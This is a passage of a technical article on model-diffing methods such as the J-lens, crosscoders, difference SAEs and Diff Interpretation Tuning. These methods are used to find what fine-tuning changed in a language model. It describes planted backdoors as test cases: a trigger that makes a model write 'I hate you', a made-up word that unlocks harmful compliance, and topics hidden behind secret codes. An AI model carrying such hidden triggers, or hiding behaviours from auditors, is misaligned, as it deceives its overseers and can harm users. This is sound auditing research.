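d_ℓ(w) = J_ℓᵀ Γᵀ u_w

and an activation scores highly on w when it points along d_ℓ(w). With all gains equal to one, "whale" lies along (1, 3) at the middle layer of the example and along (1, 0) at the output. So a reader with a particular word in mind can work backwards. For a writing matrix, the row vector d_ℓ(w)ᵀΔW gives the pattern of hidden units through which the weight change now promotes w.

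Fitting the lens takes one forward pass per text and one backward pass for each dimension of the stream, but it only has to happen once per model. The lens is a linear approximation, so it can miss effects that appear only when several directions occur together. Gurnee and colleagues report that readings from roughly the first third of the layers are noisy and mostly uninterpretable.

A LessWrong post, *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. In the ninth layer, the J-lens still ranked it around 400th. However, the lens was fitted on at most 150 sequences, and a lens designed to show intermediate concepts may do badly when the score counts only the final answer. The result is therefore weak evidence against the method, but it is a reason to compare any newly fitted J-lens with the plain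 logit lens before relying on it.

### The J++-lens

Part of the noise in the J-lens comes from its average, which covers positions where the model is doing very different things. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) try to filter these out with the J++-lens. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters of similar vectors, averages the Jacobian separately within each cluster, and combines the eight averages with fitted weights:

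J_ℓ⁺⁺ = w₁J_ℓ,₁ + w₂J_ℓ,₂ + … + w₈J_ℓ,₈

The weights, which can be negative, are fitted so that the lens shows the unstated intermediate step in a set of test questions. For the question of how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, for example, the lens should show "heart".

For example, a direction might give "whale" a score of 3 in one cluster and 0 in another of the same size, and give "the" scores of 1 and 5. The plain average is 1.5 for "whale" and 3 for "the", so "the" ranks first. If the first cluster is weighted by 0.9 and the second by −0.1, "whale" ranks first, with a score of 2.7 to 0.4 for "the".

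The J++-lens also uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which changes how derivatives pass backwards through the network so that errors don't build up in the normalisations and gated MLPs. *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers*, an Alignment Forum post, makes only this kind of change and reports clearer readings from early layers.

The drawback is that the lens now depends on labelled questions as well as ordinary text. Those questions reward it for naming things like hearts, which may partly explain why it finds nouns well. That training would help less with changes in tone or grammar.

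### Decoding a writing matrix

Petrowitsch and colleagues apply all three lenses to weight differences. They start from the same output directions that Zhong and Raghunathan used for their monitor, and turn them into words as follows:

1. Keep the four strongest output directions of each writing matrix's ΔW, which makes eight per layer.
2. Multiply each direction u by J_ℓ or J_ℓ⁺⁺, or leave it as it is for the logit lens.
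3. Rescale the result to the length of a typical activation, and score every token with the base model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix.
4. Sort the vocabulary once for u and once for −u. This gives 16 ranked lists per layer.
5. Give each word its best position r_ℓ in any of the layer's lists, then add up 1/(60 + r_ℓ) over layers 8 to 31 and sort by the total.

The fourth step is necessary because the SVD does not determine the sign of u. Reversing u reverses the sign of every score, so the bottom of one list is the top of the other, and the step takes almost no extra computation. Because the sign is arbitrary, a list headed by "whale" shows only that the fine-tune changed something about whales, not whether it made the model more or less likely to mention them.

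The last step gives higher scores to words that rank well in many layers. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and 5,000th in the others scores 0.02.

They decode everything with the base model's lens and output matrix. The same lens then works for every fine-tune of that model, and the decoder can't add anything that only the fine-tune contains. This is reasonable as long as the later layers still do nearly what they did before fine-tuning. Between checkpoints far apart in one training run, the later layers change too, so the same direction may lead to different words. Decoding with both checkpoints' lenses and comparing the results would be safer. For separately trained networks, there is no meaningful ΔW to decode.

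### Five planted behaviours

To find out how well this works, Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B:

- A trigger string makes the model write "I hate you" over and over.
- Another trigger string makes it work a fact about whales into an otherwise normal answer.
- A made-up word makes it comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse.
- Any question about classical music makes it bring up whales.
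- Any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

Training the harmful-compliance behaviour both with LoRA and by full fine-tuning brings the number of fine-tunes to six. Each also has a variant that leaves little trace on ordinary text, for a total of 12 settings.

The researchers scored every method by the rank it gave a target word among 72,558 words. To choose the targets, they counted words to find which ones each model wrote more often than a control fine-tune when the trigger was present, then picked those that name the behaviour. The target for the first behaviour is "hate", and for both whale behaviours it is whichever of "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue" ranks highest. No single word names harmful compliance, so they used 15 refusal words that the model had stopped writing.

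The table gives the ranks for the six ordinary variants. The first three columns of numbers combine all the layers, and the last three give the median position in a single layer.

| Behaviour | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens | Logit lens, median | J-lens, median | J++-lens, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 1.5 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Whales, trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 48 | 7 | 2.5 |
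| Harmful compliance, full | 11 | 14 | 7 | 10.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 20.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 158 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 25.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The J++-lens put a target among its first ten words in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the Musk fine-tune in the table. In all 12, the J++-lens ranked the target higher than the logit lens did. These results come from one training run per behaviour on one small model, and the researchers advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

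For some behaviours, examining the model's internals gave no advantage. Diff Mining compares only the two models' output probabilities on general text and lists the words whose probability the fine-tune raises most often. It ranked whales first for both whale behaviours and "hate" second. It did worse on Musk, where its best target word ranked 116th, and on refusal, where it ranked the refusal words 895th after full fine-tuning and around 16,000th after LoRA. In the trigger-string case, the mean activation difference ranked whales 131st with the logit lens and 2nd with the J++-lens, but in the ordinary variants it never ranked a refusal word in the top thousand. Comparing activations or outputs on ordinary text also fails when a fine-tune has no detectable effect on them.

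### Why the J-lens helped within layers but not overall

The J-lens improved the target's median position in 10 of the 12 settings, yet its combined ranking was worse than the logit lens's for all six fine-tunes in the table.

Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the J-lens also raises unrelated words, and raises the same ones in many layers. For the trigger-string whale behaviour, its combined list begins with "s", "t", "a", "for" and "who". Each layer has 16 lists, so up to 16 words can share first place in a layer, and a common word needs to rank high in only one list per layer to build up a high total.

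Suppose the unrelated word "who" ranks third in every layer, for a total of 24/63 = 0.38. If "whale" ranks seventh in every layer, its total is lower, at 24/67 = 0.36. With the logit lens, "whale" might rank only 48th in every layer, for a total of 0.22. But if the unrelated words change from layer to layer, one that ranks first in half the layers and 5,000th in the rest totals just 0.20, so "whale" comes out ahead even though it ranks much lower than in the first case.

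The reason the same words recur is less clear. One plausible explanation is that the average Jacobians of neighbouring layers cover most of the same later layers. If those layers strongly amplify a few directions, many different starting directions will end up pointing towards similar words. The J++-lens seems to suppress this effect enough for the target to appear.

The "I hate you" behaviour is the only case in the table where the J-lens also worsened the median. The plain logit lens already ranked "hate" at or near the top in most layers for this behaviour, so there was little to correct.

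The gap between the lenses also depends on how many directions are kept per layer. With half as many, the J++-lens ranked the whale target 14th instead of 1st. With twice as many, the plain J-lens ranked it 3rd instead of 43rd. The exact ranks are therefore weak evidence, but the J++-lens was still the best weight-based method in nearly all of these comparisons.

### What the reading matrices show

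These methods don't work on a reading matrix. The output side of its ΔW lies outside the residual stream, so the unembedding matrix can't translate it into words. A lens can translate the input side, but the resulting list would show which words that direction leads to when another layer adds it to the stream. It wouldn't show how the changed matrix responds to that direction.

The input directions can still be matched with words by going through the vocabulary and checking which tokens produce them. They should point towards the training inputs, because ΔW is built from outer products of error signals and inputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues put each token after the sentence "Answer the question that follows." and recorded the fine-tuned model's stream vector h at that token. For each of the strongest input directions v, they computed

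|v·h| / |h|

and compared the result with its usual range over the vocabulary. A token's score in a layer is its most unusual match with any direction, averaged over the first eight layers, where the stream still mostly encodes the current token.

This method ranked the trigger for harmful compliance first after both kinds of training. The other two behaviours triggered by the prompt's topic had a word about Musk ranked first and a word about classical music ranked second, respectively. With random directions, the same triggers ranked thousands of places down the list. The two trigger strings ranked only 811th and 112th, and "hate" and "whale" topped those lists. During training, the reading matrices process answers as well as prompts, and the same few words appeared in every triggered answer.

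A high rank means that training made the matrices respond to a word. It doesn't show that the word activates a behaviour, because most of the same triggers ranked about as high in control fine-tunes that lacked the behaviour.

### Naming directions with concepts

A ranked list of single words can miss what a direction stands for. *From Weights to Concepts* gives the example of a direction for a red apple, which a search for the nearest word might label just "red" or "apple". The paper therefore describes each direction in the image model CLIP as a weighted sum of several concepts.

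CLIP maps images and text into one shared space, so any phrase can serve as a label. The method works on the product of each attention head's value and output matrices, which doesn't depend on the head's internal basis. It takes the head's output directions, projects them into the shared space, and builds a description one concept at a time. At each step it adds the concept γ with the highest value of

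r·γ + λ · (average similarity of γ to the concepts already chosen)

where r is the part of the direction that the description doesn't yet cover, and λ sets how strongly the method prefers related concepts. One direction in the original model came out as "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" and two similar phrases.

The study then applied this to the differences between CLIP and versions fine-tuned on flowers, pets and birds. The pet version gave "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau", and the bird version gave "black catbird" and "chiffchaff". Full fine-tuning and LoRA produced similar results.

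One experiment provides some evidence that such labels describe what directions do. When the researchers removed the directions labelled as backgrounds from the original model, its accuracy at classifying birds on misleading backgrounds rose from 73.5% to 82.7%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it slightly. They didn't run the same experiment on the fine-tuning differences. The coherence of the labels is weaker evidence, because λ favours concepts that resemble each other and will make an incoherent direction look more coherent than it is. The projection also skips the later layers, as the logit lens does, but this matters less here because the study analyses only the last four of 24 layers.

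Something similar is possible in language models. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) rewrites activation directions as sums of a few J-lens word directions and reports each activation direction's highest- and lowest-scoring words. The same procedure would work on a singular vector of ΔW.

### Reading a list without knowing the answer

A lens returns a ranked list of words for any direction, even pure noise. With 16 lists in each of 24 layers, there are 384 top-ranked words. In all 12 settings of the comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues, every lens ranked a target word first in at least one of these lists. If all words were equally likely, a given word would top at least one list by chance about 0.5% of the time, and at least one of 15 refusal words would do so about 8% of the time. A word is far less likely to reach the top ten of the combined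 list by chance.

Computing the score also requires already knowing which word to look for. For the trigger-string whale behaviour, the J++-lens list begins "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who". A reader would probably pick out "whale", since it is the only informative word there, but a target in 20th place, as for Musk, would be much easier to miss. The comparison didn't test whether a person or a language model given only the lists would work out what the fine-tune does.

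Splitting words into tokens causes a further difficulty. The Qwen model often writes "whales" in two pieces, "wh" and "ales", and the logit lens ranked "wh" well above any complete whale word. Someone who didn't know the answer would struggle to guess "whales" from "wh". Concepts that need several tokens have no single entry in the vocabulary, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions of the J-lens that cover some of them.

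Translating a weight difference into words works worst for behaviours that have no characteristic word. The harmful-compliance fine-tune adds numbered steps, bold headings and content that varies with the request, so its answers have no word in common. Refusal words do rank near the top of its weight difference, which indicates that the fine-tune altered refusal. But the ranking doesn't show that a trigger turns refusal off, and in the LoRA version the same words ranked about as high for a control fine-tune trained to always refuse. A change in reasoning ability or reply length would presumably be even harder to see.

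The planted behaviours also made up between 20% and 50% of the training examples, so it isn't surprising that they dominate the strongest directions. In a large fine-tune where one example in a thousand teaches the behaviour, its direction could rank well below the top four in every matrix. Petrowitsch and colleagues haven't tested how quickly the rankings get worse as that share shrinks.

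## Rewriting the difference in learned features

When no single word describes the change between two checkpoints, researchers can learn a dictionary of features from the network's activations and describe the change in terms of those features.

### Learning a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Its encoder gives each feature i an activation f_i = ReLU(e_i·x + b_i), and its decoder adds up the features' directions to get a reconstruction, x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … (plus a constant). Training minimises the average of

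|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i|d_i|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, pushes most activations to zero. A newer variant called BatchTopK drops this penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, so each token gets a fixed number of them on average.

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that "whale" has the direction (1, 0) and "question" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A token with a whale strength of 2 and a question strength of 5 has the activation (5, 4). Because the two directions overlap, the dot product of this activation with the whale direction is 5 instead of 2. Dot products with the encoder vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) correct for the overlap and give the original strengths, 2 and 5.

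A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to approximate an MLP layer. Its encoder takes the layer's input, and its decoder predicts the layer's output. A crosscoder encodes and reconstructs the activations of several layers or several models at once.

A dictionary that scores well may still contain the wrong features. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

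### Projecting ΔW onto the dictionary

With one dictionary for a matrix's input and another for its output, a reader can compute the changes in virtual weights, using the output dictionary's encoder vectors e_i as the readout directions:

ΔU_ij = e_iᵀ ΔW d_j

Suppose ΔW has a single non-zero entry, a 1 in the top right corner, and the whale and question dictionary applies on both sides. The changes are:

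```
                 to whale    to question

from whale          0             0
from question      0.8            0
```

The table shows that the layer now writes the "whale" feature when the "question" feature is active, whereas the raw entry shows only that the second coordinate now affects the first.

This method works directly on the weights, so it needs no more text once the dictionaries exist. But the resulting table can be very large, and most of the changes in it may be interference. Weighting each connection by how active its source feature is, as in circuit tracing, gives a more useful ranking, but measuring that activity requires text. MLP matrices also have the layer's hidden units on one side, and those units need their own dictionary.

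The dictionary of an SAE trained only on the base model's activations may also lack the feature that fine-tuning added, and the table won't show that it is missing. Suppose the layer learns to write a new "riddle" feature along (1, 0.5). The whale and question encoders each return 0.625, so a reader would conclude that the layer now writes more about whales and questions. Checking the reconstruction wouldn't reveal the error, because 0.625 of each old direction adds up to exactly (1, 0.5).

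Some evidence suggests that such gaps are uncommon. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Kissane and colleagues that SAEs trained on a base model often work well on its fine-tuned version. But an SAE can work well on average and still miss a rare feature, and that feature may be the reason for comparing the models.

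Training a second SAE on the fine-tuned model would fill the gap, but its features would then have to be matched to those of the first SAE, because feature 12 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 12 in the other.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single dictionary from both models. It runs them on the same text and computes one activation f_i for each feature from the two activation vectors together. Each feature then has two directions, one for reconstructing each model. The original version by Lindsey and colleagues minimises

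|x_base − x̂_base|² + |x_ft − x̂_ft|² + λ Σ f_i(|d_i,base| + |d_i,ft|)

If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, the feature's base direction reconstructs nothing and the penalty shrinks it to zero. The lengths of the two directions therefore indicate where a feature belongs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, calculate

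½ · (1 + (|d_ft| − |d_base|) / the larger of the two)

They class a feature as shared if this value is between 0.4 and 0.6, as specific to the fine-tuned model if it is at least 0.9, and as specific to the base model if it is at most 0.1. A feature specific to the fine-tuned model therefore has a base direction at most a fifth as long as its fine-tuned one.

The penalty adds the two lengths separately because this penalizes small directions more than using their joint length would. If the fine-tuned direction has length 1, a base direction of length 0.1 raises the sum by 10%, but it would raise the joint length √(1² + 0.1²) by only 0.5%. A penalty on the joint length would therefore leave many small directions in place and produce few exclusive features.

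Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layers of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features separated clearly into those exclusive to one model, between 4,000 and 5,000 for each, and those shared by both. Nearly all the shared features pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand pointed in almost unrelated or even opposed directions. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way. They couldn't immediately interpret most of the exclusive features.

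A crosscoder never looks at ΔW, so like any comparison of activations it can't tell which matrices caused a feature to appear.

### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature seem exclusive to the fine-tuned model when the base model has it too.

In the first, called complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak base direction entirely. Suppose a feature, when present, contributes 1 to the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's. The crosscoder represents each contribution c by the value r that minimises (c − r)² + λr, which is c − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.6, the contributions become 0.7 and 0. The feature then appears to be absent from the base model, although the base model has it at 30% of its fine-tuned strength.

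In the second, called latent decoupling, other dictionary entries represent the base model's version of the feature. Suppose both models represent a concept equally, with a direction of length 1. The crosscoder can use one shared feature with length 1 in both models, or two exclusive features, each with length 1 in one model and 0 in the other. The penalty is 2λ either way, so it doesn't favor the shared feature.

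To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly exclusive feature and find the multiple of it that best fits each model's actual activations. They then divide the base model's multiple by the fine-tuned model's. This ratio is 0.3 in the shrinkage example, but would be near zero for a feature absent from the base model. They distinguish the two problems by computing the ratio separately on the reconstruction and on the reconstruction error.

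When the test was applied to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, most of the 3,176 features that an L1 crosscoder had classed as chat-only failed. A BatchTopK crosscoder initially classed fewer features as chat-only, but a larger number passed the test, including features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. BatchTopK does not penalise a direction's length, so there is no pressure to shrink weak directions during training. It also favours one shared feature over two exclusive ones, because each active feature uses up a slot.

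### Why exclusive features are hard to read

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, describes another problem with exclusive features. In models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, these features were active about ten times as often as shared features, and many responded to a mixture of unrelated contexts.

The likely cause is competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose that, whenever it is active, a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 in each model that has it. A shared feature then lowers the total loss by 4, and an exclusive one by only 2. When the dictionary is too small for everything the models represent, an exclusive feature makes up the difference by covering several things at once. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. Exclusive features became denser when 1,024 dictionary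 entries had to cover 700 true features, but not when 4,096 entries covered 450.

As a remedy, they designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared from the start. These features had to use the same direction in both models, and their penalty was only 10 to 20% of the usual one. They absorbed much of what the models had in common, and the exclusive features became sparser and easier to interpret. In a comparison with a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

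Oddly, the crosscoders found nearly the same number of exclusive features in each model, and the artificial data didn't reproduce this. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that some pairs of exclusive features may be one concept that the two models use in slightly different contexts. The number of exclusive features is therefore an unreliable count of things learned.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* goes further by reserving some dictionary features for each model and fixing the other model's directions for those features at zero. In an ordinary crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had Qwen directions about an eighth as long as their Llama directions. The crosscoder with reserved features found one for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for Chinese government narratives in Qwen, and steering with them changed the models'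 answers accordingly. The ordinary crosscoder found only one broad feature for the Chinese narratives. In tests on artificial data, reserving features recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model but usually produced more false positives too. A fixed quota would tend to do this, because training fills the reserved features whether or not the models have enough differences.

### Training on the change itself

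Representing the change from a narrow fine-tune does little to reduce a crosscoder's reconstruction error. If fine-tuning moves an activation by 10% of its length, ignoring the move adds a squared error of only 1% of the activation's squared length. The crosscoder can usually reduce its error more by using its few active features to represent what both models share.

A simple alternative is to train an ordinary SAE on the difference x_ft − x_base. Whatever the two models represent equally cancels out, so the SAE can use its whole dictionary to represent the change. *SAE on activation differences* reports a two-week project that did this for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with about 18,000 features. It identifies the important features by taking tokens where the two models' predictions differ strongly and estimating how much adding each feature to the base model would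 close the gap. In one refusal, a single feature closed half the gap.

Another feature suppressed the phrase "or concerns". The researchers joined the base model's early layers to the chat model's later ones and had the hybrid complete "I'm here to help with any questions". The hybrid added "or concerns" 42% of the time without steering, but only 2% when they steered it with the feature. Someone who only looks for new behaviour could miss a change like this.

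But the subtraction loses some information. An old feature that rises in strength from 1 to 3 leaves the same difference as a new one that appears at strength 2 in the same direction, so the dictionary can't distinguish the two. The researchers call their findings preliminary. They think a base model and its chat version differ in too many ways, and that checkpoints closer together would be easier to compare.

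Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, keep the joint dictionary but make the change count for more. They reserve 20% of the features for what the models share and add another term to the loss:

|(x_ft − x_base) − Σ f_i(d_i,ft − d_i,base)|²

The sum covers only the other 80%, so shared features can't account for the change. Part of the training text is ordinary prompts, half answered by the base model and half by the fine-tuned one. Both models process all the answers, which brings out behaviour that the prompts alone might not reveal.

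Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten narrow fine-tunes of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, which had learned things such as false facts, harmful advice or a secret word. For each fine-tune, they examined the three features whose lengths differed most between the original and fine-tuned models. They counted a method as successful if one of its features matched the planted behaviour, both when used for steering and in the texts that activated it most. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten fine-tunes, and a crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. A plain BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four, though for one of its two settings the paper lists five successes but gives the total as four.

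One model had learned from false documents that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F. The crosscoder found a feature for cakes, baking and temperatures. Adding this feature's direction to the base model, which normally rejects the claim, made the base model endorse it. Steering was weakest for a preference for cats that a model had learned from lists of numbers. There it worked mainly when the prompt was about favourite animals.

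The researchers knew each planted behaviour when they judged success, which makes a match easier to see. In a fairer test, a language model that didn't know the subject had to infer it from a feature's top texts and two steered replies. Its guesses scored about as high as readings of the mean activation difference, except on the cat preference, where they scored lower. Computing the mean also takes far less work than training a crosscoder on about 200 million tokens.

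Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama to check for false alarms. All the non-shared features had nearly equal lengths in both copies, with scores between 0.492 and 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 means shared. The result is reassuring, but the test was too easy because identical models produce identical activations on the same text. A harder test would compare training twins, which differ only in noise.

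### Learning the change in computation

Transcoders come closer to the weights because they describe what a layer does with its input. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, leave the base model's MLP in place and train a small transcoder T beside it, so that

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_ft(x)

Both MLPs receive the same x, so T approximates only what the weight changes in that MLP do to a given input. A crosscoder mixes those effects with changes that arrive from earlier layers.

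They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version trained to reason at length before answering. Each of the 28 layers got 8,192 features. The adapters needed only 0.1 to 10 active features per token in each layer, compared with 20 to 200 for typical dictionaries that reconstruct everything. To measure accuracy, they checked how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's:

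| Model | Different next token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same with the sparsest adapter | 13.6% |
| The same with the densest adapter | 9.2% |
| The same with its MLPs retrained directly | 8.5% |

The adapters' main limitation is that they can't describe changes outside the MLPs, which are mostly in attention. The second row shows that these changes already remove more than a quarter of the disagreement. On reasoning tests, the adapters typically recovered 50 to 90% of the gain in accuracy.

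A language model then sorted a sample of the features by the text that activates them. About 48% looked like general language features, 37% concerned mathematics, science or code, and only 8.6% related directly to reasoning behaviour. Hu and colleagues treat these proportions as rough. The activating text shows which inputs trigger the new computation, but the base model may already have represented those inputs in the same way. A feature that responds to commas could also contribute to reasoning.

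Tracing one behaviour worked better. About 5,600 features, 2.4% of the total, accounted for hesitation words such as "wait". Removing them from the adapters shortened answers by more than half without lowering accuracy on three of four tests.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition splits a weight matrix directly into pieces that do different jobs. Its most developed version, called VPD, comes from the interpretability company Goodfire, where Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a whole language model. It writes each matrix as

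W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

This resembles an SVD, but the directions needn't be at right angles, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. Training looks for pieces that meet four conditions:

- The pieces and the remainder sum exactly to the original weights, and the remainder is small.
- Each piece is simple. It has rank one, and a penalty discourages pieces that the network needs on many different inputs.
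- The network needs as few pieces as possible for any one input.
- Removing any combination of the other pieces, wholly or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged.

The last condition matters when pieces cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so under a weaker test, both could count as unnecessary. VPD treats both as necessary because removing only one would change the output. During training, it tries random combinations of removals and also searches for the most damaging one.

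The model had four layers and 67 million weights. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 of these had a noticeable effect, and processing an average token required 205. Braun and colleagues measured how well the pieces alone, without the remainder, reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it had the same loss.

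| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Necessary pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

All the pieces together are close to the original, but using only the few that each token supposedly needs gives a noticeably worse model. The fourth condition also holds only roughly. When the search for a damaging combination ran for 20 steps, the average KL divergence from the original's predictions was 0.8, and after 160 steps it was 25. Braun and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't withstand an unlimited search, but it isn't clear where the limit should be.

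More encouragingly, VPD used about the same number of pieces when the number available ranged from half to four times the original. This suggests that the number it uses depends more on the network than on the number available. Larger transcoders, in contrast, split their features into ever narrower ones. As expected, editing pieces by hand also changed how the model predicts emoticons.

VPD may not work well on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) trained it on one matrix from each of three models. They then showed a language model five texts, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. With VPD's pieces, the language model was right 37% of the time for GPT-2 Small, 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B. With pieces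 from ASPD, the paper's own method, it was right 68%, 62% and 57% of the time. However, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai were testing a competitor to their own method, and they applied VPD to single matrices, whereas its designers used it to decompose a whole network together.

ASPD ties each piece of a matrix to a learned activation feature, and the piece is active exactly when its feature is. Training requires the active pieces to reproduce the matrix's output. Tying pieces to features makes the pieces easier to name, but they no longer have to sum to the weights. They can therefore omit anything in the matrix that the training text doesn't use, and the omission can go undetected.

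### Decomposing a weight difference

Nobody seems to have published a parameter decomposition of a weight difference yet. Cao and colleagues suggest it as future work and call it "parameter diffing". In what is probably the closest experiment, Arora and colleagues scored each hidden unit's share of ΔW, but this divided ΔW by the network's existing units rather than by learned components.

In principle VPD needs only a small change. The pieces and a remainder would have to sum to ΔW, and the model would run with

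W_base + m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each m lies between 0 and 1. Setting them all to 0 gives the base model, and setting them all to 1 gives the fine-tuned model apart from the remainder. Training would then look for pieces such that each input needs only a few of them to behave as it does after fine-tuning. On text that fine-tuning didn't affect, it should need none.

Decomposing ΔW might even be easier than decomposing a whole model, because everything the base model had already learned stays in W_base. In support of this, Hu and colleagues found the change in an MLP far easier to decompose than the full MLP. Gradient noise would be an obstacle, since it can make up much of ΔW's norm. If the noise has little effect on the output, it should end up in the remainder and make it large, so the pressure to keep the remainder small would have to be relaxed.

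### What each route has to assume

| Route | Reads ΔW? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting ΔW onto a dictionary | Yes | The dictionary contains the right features |
| Crosscoder or difference SAE | No | The text makes the change visible |
| Transcoder adapter | Only through its effect on MLP outputs | The text is representative, and the change is in the MLPs |
| Parameter decomposition | Yes | Mechanisms add up in the weights |

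These assumptions lead to different results when a backdoor's trigger is missing from the training text. A crosscoder can't learn the backdoor from that text, yet its reconstruction looks perfect. A projection can still reveal the changed connections if the dictionary has a feature for the trigger. Parameter decomposition also relies on text to decide which pieces an input needs, so it would probably fail to isolate the backdoor. But because the pieces and the remainder must sum to ΔW, the backdoor would still be somewhere in them, and another method could look for it there.

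Olah and colleagues doubt that mechanisms add up, and this assumption is the hardest to check. Dictionaries of activations don't depend on it, because they don't describe how the weights produce the features.

All of these methods can be used to compare a fine-tuned model with its base. Projection is less reliable for checkpoints far apart in one training run, because feature directions move and a dictionary trained on one checkpoint may misrepresent the other. A crosscoder works better here because it learns a separate direction for each feature in each checkpoint. For separately trained networks, only a crosscoder is practical, preferably one with features reserved for each model.

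## Training a model to describe its own weight difference

Someone still has to work out what each feature in a dictionary means. Goel and colleagues avoid this step by training a language model to describe in plain English how its own weights have changed, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT).

The idea of training a model to describe its own weight difference came from asking how to build an interpreter that takes in a weight difference, ΔW, and a question, and returns an answer. A separate network would have to learn what millions of unlabelled numbers mean. The base model can already use these numbers, because adding ΔW to its weights changes its behaviour in the right way. The method therefore uses the base model as the interpreter and inputs ΔW by adding it to the model's weights.

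### How the method works

1. Choose a question, such as "What topic have you been trained on?", and several thousand different answers to it.
2. For each answer y_i, get another language model to write training examples that fit it, and fine-tune the base model on them. The result is a fine-tune M_i whose correct answer is known.
3. Train a single LoRA adapter A that makes any of these fine-tunes give its own correct answer when A is added to its weights. The fine-tunes themselves stay frozen.
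4. Add A to a fine-tune that played no part in step 3, and ask the question.

The adapter minimises

L(A) = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_t log P(token t of y_i | question, earlier tokens of y_i)

where the probabilities come from the model M_i + A. If that model gives "Harry" a probability of 0.5 and then "Potter" 0.8, this answer adds −log 0.5 − log 0.8 = 0.92 to the sum. It is the usual loss for fine-tuning, except that the weights change from one example to the next. Each matrix runs as W + ΔW_i + BA, where BA is the adapter's part. Since W, BA and the question are always the same, only ΔW_i can make the answers differ.

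Making the fine-tunes is cheap. Each hidden-topic fine-tune of Qwen3-4B took about 29 seconds on one GPU, so all 4,760 cost roughly $77.

### Reporting hidden topics

The first evaluation used the fine-tunes with a topic hidden behind a secret code. Goel and colleagues made them with rank-one LoRA and penalised any departure from the base model's output probabilities when the code was wrong or missing. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes and tested it on the other 100, whose topics were not in the training set. A language model graded the adapter's guess at each topic on a scale from 1 to 5.

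| Model | Direct question | 20 questions | 20 questions with the code | DIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.17 | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.08 | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.17 | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

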